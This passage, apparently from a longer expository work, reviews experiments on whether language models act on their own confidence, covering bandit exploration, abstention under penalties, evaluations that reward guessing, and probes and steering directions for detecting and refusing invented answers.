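The game has several coloured buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own fixed average. The player has 50 presses and wants the highest total. Pressing the best button so far is tempting, but an untried one may pay more. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each button a value and always presses the button with the highest:

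value = average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely pressed. The bonus is infinite for a button with no presses, so the algorithm tries every button once before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to write down the algorithm, calculate the values and choose accordingly. Over 64 games, its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% it made the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

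In one transcript, after four presses of blue and seven of green, the model valued blue at 1.17, green at 1.47 and every other button at infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. Unlike Luria's patient, who said "right" while raising her left hand, the model did what it had just said it should do. Its mistake was to draw the wrong conclusion from its own figures. Schmied and colleagues graded the reasoning on the figures alone, so their percentages do not show how often the model reached the right conclusion and then ignored it.

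The gap is also narrower than it looks from the percentages. Once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice and the right choice are the same, so every greedy error happened while at least one button was still untried. A model that keeps pressing green faces the same decision every turn, so a single tendency to avoid untried buttons can produce dozens of errors in a game. When the experimenters had models try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the algorithm. The model seems to have had trouble exploring rather than a general inability to act on what it had worked out.

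Schmied and colleagues reduced that reluctance to explore by training smaller Gemma models on the points they won. A bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

### A source that reports the opposite

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether models act on their judgement of a source's honesty. In each round of a game, the model picks one of two options, one of which wins a point, and a source reports the result. The source is accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the winning option may have changed, the source may have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both, or neither. The model also sees a verified record of the result of one later round. If the record contradicts the source, the source is lying and will keep lying.

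The last two rounds introduce a new pair of options, C and D. Suppose the source reports that C paid and D did not. If the source is lying, D pays. Nik Khah asked the models in one prompt whether the source was honest, and in a separate prompt which of the new options paid. The two prompts were identical up to the question, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing any reasoning.

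Two Qwen models and a Llama model recognised a lying source at least 93% of the time. When they did, the Qwen models chose the right new option in only 12% to 20% of cases and the Llama model in 37% to 44%. They mostly chose the option that the source had reported as the winner.

The two prompts may not test the same state of knowledge, so this result may not be a failure to act on knowledge, although it looks like one. A model carries nothing over from one prompt to another. It processes the shared history in the same way both times, but it may compare the record with the source's report only when a question requires it. The question about honesty requires this comparison directly, while the question about C and D requires the model to work out that honesty matters, check the record, and reverse the report before producing one letter. A similar doubt applies to Duncan's participants, who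 ignored the plus sign when it appeared but could explain it after the trial.

One of Nik Khah's controls supports this reading. When the prompt stated whether the source had begun lying, the models chose the right new option about 99% of the time. Since they could reverse a report when told the source was lying, they more likely failed in the second prompt because they never concluded that it was lying. Asking both questions in one conversation, with the model's first answer still visible, would test this directly.

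The models' verdicts were also less reliable than their success with liars suggests. The larger Qwen model called every lying source a liar, but it also called honest sources liars in 38% of cases where nothing had changed and 58% of cases where the winning option had changed. All four situations were equally common, so about a third of its accusations were false. Some of its correct verdicts may reflect a readiness to accuse more than an inference from the record.

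### RiskEval

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, avoid the problem of separate prompts by asking for an answer and a confidence rating together. Their test, RiskEval, has the same rules as Ruth and Tom's quiz, with a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ). With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A model that is 67% confident should therefore abstain, because answering would score 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points on average.

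Wang and colleagues gave ten models the test, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The prompt stated the penalty but left the models to work out the threshold. The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The researchers checked whether each decision was the best one given the model's stated confidence. They also calculated what the model would have scored if a simple rule had made the decisions from that confidence.

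The table shows results for five of the models on this exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable, which turns −2.63 into −0.24. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the proportion correct.

| Model | Average confidence | Calibration error | Decisions consistent with confidence | Score | Score if confidence had been obeyed |
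|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 points | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 73 points | 61.9% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 84 points | 14.8% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 47 points | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. All ten would have scored better if their stated confidence had determined when they abstained.

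Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to use confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain when not confident enough. This made almost no difference. They infer a deep habit of answering that prompting cannot easily override. However, both versions of the prompt also told the model to "Provide your best answer in your own words", which encourages it to answer. Both also asked for the answer before the confidence rating, so a model that followed that order would commit to an answer before rating its confidence. Asking for the rating first and dropping the request for a best answer would test the habit more fairly.

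### Do the models know?

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models did not act in line with their stated confidence, but this is much weaker evidence of a gap between accurate knowledge and action, because that confidence was so inaccurate. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% with a calibration error of 58 points, which implies that only about 9% of its answers were right if it was overconfident throughout. Even if all ten models had acted on their stated confidence, they would have scored below zero, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by always abstaining.

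The improvement from obeying stated confidence mostly measures the benefit of abstaining on a very hard exam. A model that stated 50% confidence for every question would abstain on all of them under the rule and score zero, which is better than any model in the table. The improvement therefore also does not show that a model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Consistency is also a crude measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest figure in the table, but largely because it was confident enough to justify answering. Like Tom, it acted reasonably on poor information. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 14.8%, but its average confidence of 91% was just short of the thresholds, which ran from 91% to 99%. Answering with confidence one point below the threshold lowers the score as much as answering with confidence 50 points below it.

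Some models' confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones, as Ines's did. GPT-5-mini's confidence was far too high, but when Wang and colleagues discarded its answers, starting with the least confident, the accuracy of the rest averaged 27% over the whole process, compared with about 9% for all its answers together. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence did not help in this way.

The better evidence for knowledge without action comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5-mini's average confidence on these questions was 86%, and its calibration error was only nine points. At high penalties, 16% of its decisions were consistent with its confidence. It scored −0.181, but would have scored 0.007 if all its decisions had been consistent with its confidence. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model with a similar calibration error, made decisions consistent with its confidence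 only once in 200 times.

Even this result mainly concerns the threshold. A model that declined every question on which its confidence was below 30%, whatever the penalty, would have perfect coupling, like Helen, and still do badly in RiskEval at a penalty of 10. Other experiments find that confidence does influence which questions a model declines, so a model with a fixed threshold can still be using its confidence to decide when to answer.

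### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that the way developers grade models encourages them to answer even when their own confidence is too low to justify it. They first made this argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

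Grading on accuracy alone can rank a model higher even when it makes far more errors. According to OpenAI's summary, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, its o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, but subtracting a point for each error would give it −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

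Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, and tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Unlike the models in RiskEval, all four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of three and nine points, each scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

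The same study suggests that the models had useful information they were not using. The researchers had each model answer every question twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. With a penalty of one point, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The procedure works like an external compensation, since the researchers, not the model, decided to check every answer.

The grading argument explains why a model would have a low threshold for answering, but it does not fully explain why the threshold stays low when the prompt announces a large penalty. A student used to guessing in exams can stop when the rules change. Changing the grading may not solve the problem either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes earlier training experiments in which models trained for one particular penalty did well at high penalties, but a single model trained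 to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly.

Wang and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, as evidence that models have a strong tendency to answer. The benchmark, subtitled "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions", tests whether models decline questions that have no answer. Failures on it are harder to interpret than failures on RiskEval, because a model may answer an unanswerable question out of habit or because it hasn't noticed that the question is unanswerable, which would be a failure of monitoring.

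### When the prompt states the threshold

In RiskEval, models have to work out the threshold for abstaining themselves, so some may have failed at the arithmetic. Moon removed that step by telling models to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models and varied the threshold and the wording of the prompt. Half the prompts had an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

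| Average abstention rate | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

One line of wording raised abstention by about 70 points, while changing the threshold made almost no difference. With the line, these models had little room to abstain more often. But some other models that Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their rates by at most 3.4 points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes.

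Wording may also explain part of the difference between RiskEval and Kalai and colleagues' results. A penalty of λ for errors and a reward of λ ÷ (1 + λ) for abstaining call for the same decisions, but RiskEval announced a penalty and Kalai and colleagues a reward. *I-CALM* (2026) tested both incentives on GPT-5 mini. With one point for a right answer, a one-point penalty for a wrong one and 0.4 points for abstaining, 42% of the answers it gave were wrong. Multiplying the penalty by a hundred left that figure at about 43%, but multiplying the reward for abstaining by a hundred lowered it to 29%. With the larger reward, the model should have abstained every time, because abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only one, but it still answered some questions.

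Moon's study comes closest to a recent rerun of these tests, but it uses small models. None of the experiments described here includes a model newer than Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Moon also supplied the confidence in a prompt that showed a model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the same choice without a question or answer attached.

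When the prompt supplies a probability, poor monitoring cannot easily explain a model's failure to use it, although some of the models also gave weight to their own view of the answer. Qwen3-14B did much better on this test, scoring 0.46. But when it judged its own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

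## Language models whose confidence predicts when they abstain

The penalty experiments mostly tested whether models change their threshold for answering when the stakes change. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also tested whether confidence influences which questions language models decline, and found that it does.

The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten as multiple choice with one right option and three wrong ones. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. In the second, they could choose a fifth option to abstain. In the third, the researchers altered one model's internal activity. In the fourth, they told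 the models how confident they had to be to answer.

### Forced answers and free choices

The researchers measured confidence in the first phase, before the model could abstain. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its log-probability confidence is based on the probability of the option it chooses. These probabilities were too high, so the researchers scaled them down with a correction fitted on 1,000 other questions. They also collected verbal confidence by showing the model its own answer in a separate prompt and having it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

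In the first phase, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. In the second, it could abstain, and it declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. A ten-point increase in first-phase confidence, measured from log-probabilities, lowered the chance of abstaining in the second phase by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, at about 77%. That figure depends on the statistical model, and the coefficients they print for confidence alone imply 56%.

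Confidence might predict abstention only because both depend on something else, such as how hard a question is. To check this, the researchers also measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and its topic. When they analysed all of these together, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as any other measure.

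The other three models showed the same link between confidence and abstention, but with very different thresholds. The accuracies in the fourth column are calculated from each model's shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed | Right among answers given | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
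| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, which raised its accuracy on the rest by only about five percentage points. Assuming it would have given the same answers without the option to abstain, about 60% of the answers it withheld were right, compared with 69% of those it gave. With one point for a right answer and none for an abstention, GPT-4o's choices score higher than both answering everything and answering nothing only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 1.5 and 2.2 points.

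GPT-4o loosely followed its confidence when deciding which questions to answer, but its confidence could have supported a better selection. On the test questions, log-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75. (The 0.90 in the paper's main text comes from the questions used to fit the correction.) With an AUROC of 0.75, GPT-4o would have been right roughly 80% of the time if it had answered only the 43% of questions where it was most confident, assuming that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width.

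The prompt may be partly to blame. It falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." This gave the models a reason to decline questions they could have answered.

The result also covers only models that abstained often enough to study. The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Llama may have had a very low confidence threshold for abstaining, or its few abstentions may have been unrelated to confidence. As with Ruth, there is little data for measuring coupling.

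### Changing confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention does not show that one causes the other. To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal workings are open to inspection. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can average the activations from two kinds of situation and subtract the second average from the first. Steering means adding this difference, called a direction, to the activations during a new task, which pushes the model towards the state it has in the first kind of situation.

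The researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained, and calculated how far its confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the abstain option. They derived a direction for high confidence from the difference between Gemma's activations on 25 questions where this margin was large and 25 where it was small. They then steered Gemma along this direction on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

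Steering could reduce abstention by making Gemma more confident, or by making it readier to answer at the same level of confidence. The researchers separated these effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Each unit of steering raised their measure of confidence by about 0.11, and each unit of that measure lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the two (before rounding) gives an effect through confidence of −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The effect through greater readiness to answer was −0.22, or 26%. They concluded that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

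That conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers measured confidence in this phase. They used the change in the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the change in the probability of the abstain option. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstain option was more probable than the best answer. The measure is very close to the decision, so almost anything that made Gemma abstain more would appear to work through confidence. In their analysis of the fourth phase, the researchers describe confidence measured while abstaining is possible as "post-decisional".

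The steering direction has a similar weakness. The researchers built it partly from Gemma's preference for the abstain option, so adding it may make that option more or less attractive without changing how good the answer seems. The experiment shows that steering can control abstention, but it is weaker evidence that steering does so by changing confidence in the answer.

### Telling a model what threshold to use

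In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to silently estimate the chance that its answer was right. The model was to give that answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it declined. The two influences were about equally strong. Kumaran and colleagues summarise its behaviour with a fitted rule. The threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain is

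indifference point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

and the chance of abstaining rises gradually as the stated threshold passes this point. At 80% confidence, the indifference point is about 46%. The rule implies that GPT-4o would then abstain 24% of the time at a threshold of 10%, 53% at a threshold of 50% and 80% at a threshold of 90%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would never abstain at the first two thresholds and always abstain at the third.

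With four options, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 25%, so a threshold of 10% should produce no abstentions. Yet at that threshold, the rule predicts that GPT-4o will abstain 44% of the time on a question where its confidence is 64%. Moon cites a 2026 result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at the same threshold.

In GPT-4o's rule, one extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of threshold. The ideal is 1. DeepSeek came close at 1.05, while Qwen's figure was 1.49 and Gemma's was 0.66.

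With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the effect does not depend on one wording. But because the researchers chose the prompt for its effect, the result shows only that Gemma can use a stated threshold, not that it usually does.

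### What a verbal rating predicts

In this experiment, verbal confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Yet adding verbal confidence to log-probability confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. The study's lead author investigated this further in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026), which argues that a verbal rating reflects how ready a model is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

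In the new experiment, a model answered a question and rated its answer in a separate prompt. It then saw the answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The answer stayed the same, as in free report, whereas in the earlier experiment the model chose again once it could abstain. Kumaran tested four models on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions with ten options each. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

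He compared how well confidence predicted the model's decision with how well it predicted the truth:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first AUROC measures how well the model's confidence separates the answers it gave from those it withheld, and the second measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4o rated its confidence in its SimpleQA answers from 0 to 100, the AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.61, a gap of about 0.24.

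Verbal confidence had an average gap of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The average gap for log-probability confidence was indistinguishable from zero across 23 combinations, although on SimpleQA it was 0.10 in GPT-4o and 0.14 in Gemma 3.

Four models in the 46 combinations, including Gemini 3 Flash, write out their reasoning before answering. Their verbal ratings had a positive gap in 15 of 16 tests. Log-probability confidence is a poorer comparison for these models because their written reasoning usually determines the answer before they give it, so the answer's probability is close to 100% whether or not it is right.

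A gap can arise even when a rating only estimates correctness. In the free-report example, Helen's confidence was higher for the right answer in 23 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.96, and it perfectly separated the answers she gave from those she withheld, an AUROC of 1. Her gap is therefore 0.04. For anyone who follows their confidence perfectly, the gap is 1 minus the AUROC for correctness, so good control combined with poor monitoring produces a large gap.

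### What is left after removing the evidence

Kumaran tried to solve this problem by removing from each verbal rating the part that log-probability confidence could predict. For example, if a model's log-probability confidence in an answer usually goes with a verbal rating of 70%, but the model rates this answer at 85%, the remainder is +15 points. He reasoned that if verbal confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainders are noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention.

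For ratings given as phrases, the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence could not predict had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting abstention over the eight combinations of model and question set. Its median for predicting correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from log-probability confidence whatever verbal confidence could predict. The remainder had medians of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. The part specific to verbal confidence was therefore not reliably better at predicting abstention, but it differed in carrying no information about whether the answer was right. Kumaran took this as evidence that verbal ratings contain a separate component tied to commitment.

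The remainder could also be a mistaken belief about the answer. A woman with a vivid false memory will rate her answer highly and volunteer it. Her certainty predicts that she will answer, not whether she is right, but her rating is still a sincere estimate of correctness. Similarly, if a model acts on its estimate of correctness, any errors in that estimate, including random noise, will also help predict its actions.

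In some cases, the remainders were worse than guessing at predicting correctness. Kumaran gives this result particular weight because extra evidence about the answer could not cause it. But it could occur if a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, because the remainder is then highest where log-probability confidence is lowest, so wrong answers tend to have higher remainders. Gemma 4, a newer Google model, rated 98.6% of its MMLU-Pro answers at 100, and its remainders had an AUROC for correctness of about 0.22. Kumaran set that case aside as uninformative, but milder repetition could have lowered other figures in the same way.

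### Inside the model after it has answered

Kumaran also recorded Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. He trained probes, which are simple classifiers that each extract one piece of information from these activations. One probe predicted whether Gemma 4 would later withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. For activations recorded at the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for withholding and 0.53 for correctness.

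The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. In the pattern that predicted the decision, the answers formed two clusters rather than a smooth scale. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and Gemma 4 then withheld 15.3%.

The request to commit or abstain was the same for every question, so whatever made Gemma 4 withhold one answer and give another must have come from the question, the options and the answer. The model had already processed all of these before the request, so it is not very surprising that a probe could predict the decision at that point. It is more informative that one simple probe achieved an AUROC about 0.12 higher than the three confidence measures combined (log-probability confidence and both kinds of verbal rating). Even together, those measures miss part of what determines abstention.

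Kumaran then built two steering directions from the activations after the answer, one for high verbal confidence and one for high log-probability confidence, and removed from each whatever it shared with the other. Steering Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence made it abstain more. Steering it towards high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. Steering with the log-probability direction also changed abstention.

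This answers much of the objection to the earlier steering experiment, because the model had no option to abstain when he recorded these activations. It also makes the link between verbal confidence and abstention harder to dismiss as a coincidence. But the test covered one model and 200 questions. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

If Kumaran is right, a model's verbal confidence rating is partly a forecast of what the model will do, so agreement between its ratings and its behaviour is weak evidence that it knows when it is wrong. If the ratings are instead sincere but mistaken estimates, they show what the model treats as likely, but its monitoring is poor. In both cases, researchers who use ratings to measure monitoring need to compare them with the right answers before concluding that the model can recognise its errors.

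### Coupling without a moving threshold

These results seem to conflict with RiskEval, in which models kept answering almost everything as the penalty for errors rose. A stated threshold and a stated penalty can require the same decisions. Under the scoring rule in *Answer or Abstain* (2026), telling a model to answer only if it is at least 75% sure is equivalent to announcing a penalty of three points, and a threshold of 90% is equivalent to a penalty of nine.

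The conflict mostly disappears once coupling and threshold adjustment are treated as separate abilities. In Kumaran's experiment, a change of wording moved the threshold a lot but hardly affected the coupling. The standard prompt warned models to be careful. When a neutral version left the warning out, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but its confidence ratings from 0 to 100 still predicted which answers it withheld almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.82 instead of 0.84.

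RiskEval changed the stakes instead of the tone, and the models' threshold for abstaining barely changed. But the consistency scores that Wang and colleagues report do not show whether the models abstained on the questions they were less sure of. A link between confidence and abstention would have been hard to detect anyway, because the models answered almost every question.

GPT-4o did adjust to stated thresholds, but far too little. Moon also describes an earlier multiple-choice study in which leading models declined more questions as the penalty grew. They chose better when the researchers presented the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score, so part of the difficulty may be combining these steps.

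Having to convert a penalty into a threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because Moon's small models, and Gemma 3 with its original prompt, barely responded even to a threshold stated in the prompt. Testing the same models on the same questions, once with a stated threshold and once with the equivalent penalty, would show how much the conversion contributes.

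## Detection and correction of errors inside language models

Kumaran's probe predicted from Gemma 4's activations whether the model would withhold an answer. Other researchers have trained probes to detect errors, and some of these probes find errors far more reliably than the models' own reports do. A probe shows that researchers can extract some information from a model, but the model may not use that information. An accurate error probe therefore doesn't establish that a model, like Teuber's card sorter, knows it is wrong and fails to act on that knowledge.

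### What a probe shows

To train a probe, researchers collect sets of activations and label each set, for example as "right answer" or "wrong answer". They then find the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the labels.

Steering can test whether the model uses the information. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reliably changed the language a model wrote in by adding a direction that distinguishes between languages. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a direction in a very small model that showed whether a name had appeared before, and tested whether this direction caused the model's errors. Removing it instead made the errors more common, lowering accuracy from 32% to as low as 23%.

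A probe can detect errors well from a model's activations and still add very little to what the output already shows, so it helps to check the output too. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first predicted errors from everything available in the output and then added the activations. This raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 for open-ended questions and 0.039 for multiple choice.

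### Real and invented names

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated real names from invented ones perfectly (AUROC of 1).

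The signal probably reflects how familiar a name is. One component of the model also separated obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly. Even before any processing, a simple property of the name's input identified 83% of names correctly. Familiarity would still be a useful guide to when to decline.

The researchers then looked for one direction in the model's activations that detects invented names and another that produces refusals. They built the detection direction in two ways. The first was to take the average difference between the activations for invented and real names. The second used the model's output vocabulary, in which each word has a vector that makes the word more likely when added to the activations. They averaged the vectors for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". They used the second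 method for the refusal direction too, subtracting the average for words such as "Yes" from the average for words such as "cannot".

Both detection directions separated invented names from real ones almost perfectly, while the refusal direction had an AUROC of only about 0.7. Steering with the first detection direction made the model invent more answers. Steering with the second cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%, without causing any refusals of real questions. This is a large effect, although the paper describes the second direction as one that "barely steers behavior".

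A smaller test also gives little reason to think that the refusal direction works better. The model refused to answer about 12 of 20 invented names without steering, 17 with the detection direction, and 16 with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction.

### The angle between detecting and refusing

Galeone and colleagues measured how closely two detection directions align with the refusal direction, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) for the vocabulary-based detection direction and −0.06 for the activation-based one. Unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the researchers treat 0.12 as a weak but real alignment. They found similar values, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models.

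The word lists could explain much of this consistency. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the vector for "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. Each of the ten words in the detection direction has a weight of 1/5, and each of the eight in the refusal direction has a weight of 1/4. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, the shared words alone would give

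cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) ÷ (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

The researchers used the same lists for every model, so similar cosines may say more about the lists than about how the models work.

For comparison, the researchers studied output formatting. When asked for data in JSON format, Gemma always wrapped it in a code block. The researchers took the vector for the opening brace and subtracted the vector for the mark that starts a code block. Adding the resulting direction removed the code blocks every time, and the researchers could also use it to detect whether the model was about to write one. The behaviour consists of choosing between those two symbols, which makes these results less surprising.

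The researchers concluded that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that controls it does not predict whether the behaviour can be steered. The angles of zero for formatting and 83 degrees for invented names do not show that steering works when the angle is small, since the formatting angle is zero only because one direction both detects and controls formatting. When the researchers built a separate formatting detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled formatting.

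Steering with the detection direction turned 15 degrees towards refusal (a cosine of 0.97 with the original) raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one mistaken refusal among 55 real questions. The comparison was with no steering, so it is unclear how much the turn itself helped.

An earlier study suggests that Gemma 2 2B detects unfamiliar names and normally uses that information when it refuses to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) broke the model's activations down into thousands of separate features and found one that responded to unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse almost every question, and removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

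Galeone and colleagues also strengthened a feature that responded to unfamiliar names, but nothing changed. Their feature came from layer 22 of 26, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found the best features in the middle layers. The model's answer may already be determined by layer 22.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each name. Its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names, and steering shifted them only slightly. The signal affects whether the model refuses more than what it reports about its own knowledge. This is somewhat like how some paralysed patients adjust their grip while denying the paralysis.

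### The claimed double dissociation

Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, refused all the questions about invented names, although its detection and refusal directions were also nearly perpendicular. Galeone and colleagues call the contrast with Gemma a double dissociation. In their view, Gemma detects invented names but does not refuse to answer questions about them, while Llama refuses without relying on the detection direction.

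A double dissociation would require a model that refuses appropriately while its detection is impaired. Llama answers questions about real things and refuses those about invented ones, so it must be able to tell them apart. The case of the old man with the pill organiser raised the same problem. Galeone and colleagues accept that information about whether a thing is real affects Llama's refusals, but leave open how.

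It may even lie close to the detection direction. When pushed the opposite way along its own version of the 15-degree direction, Llama made up answers for 80% of 15 invented names and still answered the real questions correctly.

### Missed clinical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers could use a language model's internal signals to correct its medical errors. They gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard. The model's written answers caught 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtracted the sensitivity from the AUROC and reported the difference, 53 percentage points, as the gap between what the model knows and what it does.

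Sensitivity is the share of hazards that the model flags, so it depends on how readily the model flags a case, whereas AUROC depends only on how the cases rank. Ines, the overconfident quiz player, had an AUROC of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, because she withheld none of her wrong answers at the original penalty. Subtracting her sensitivity from her AUROC would give a gap of 100 points, even though she acted in line with her confidence.

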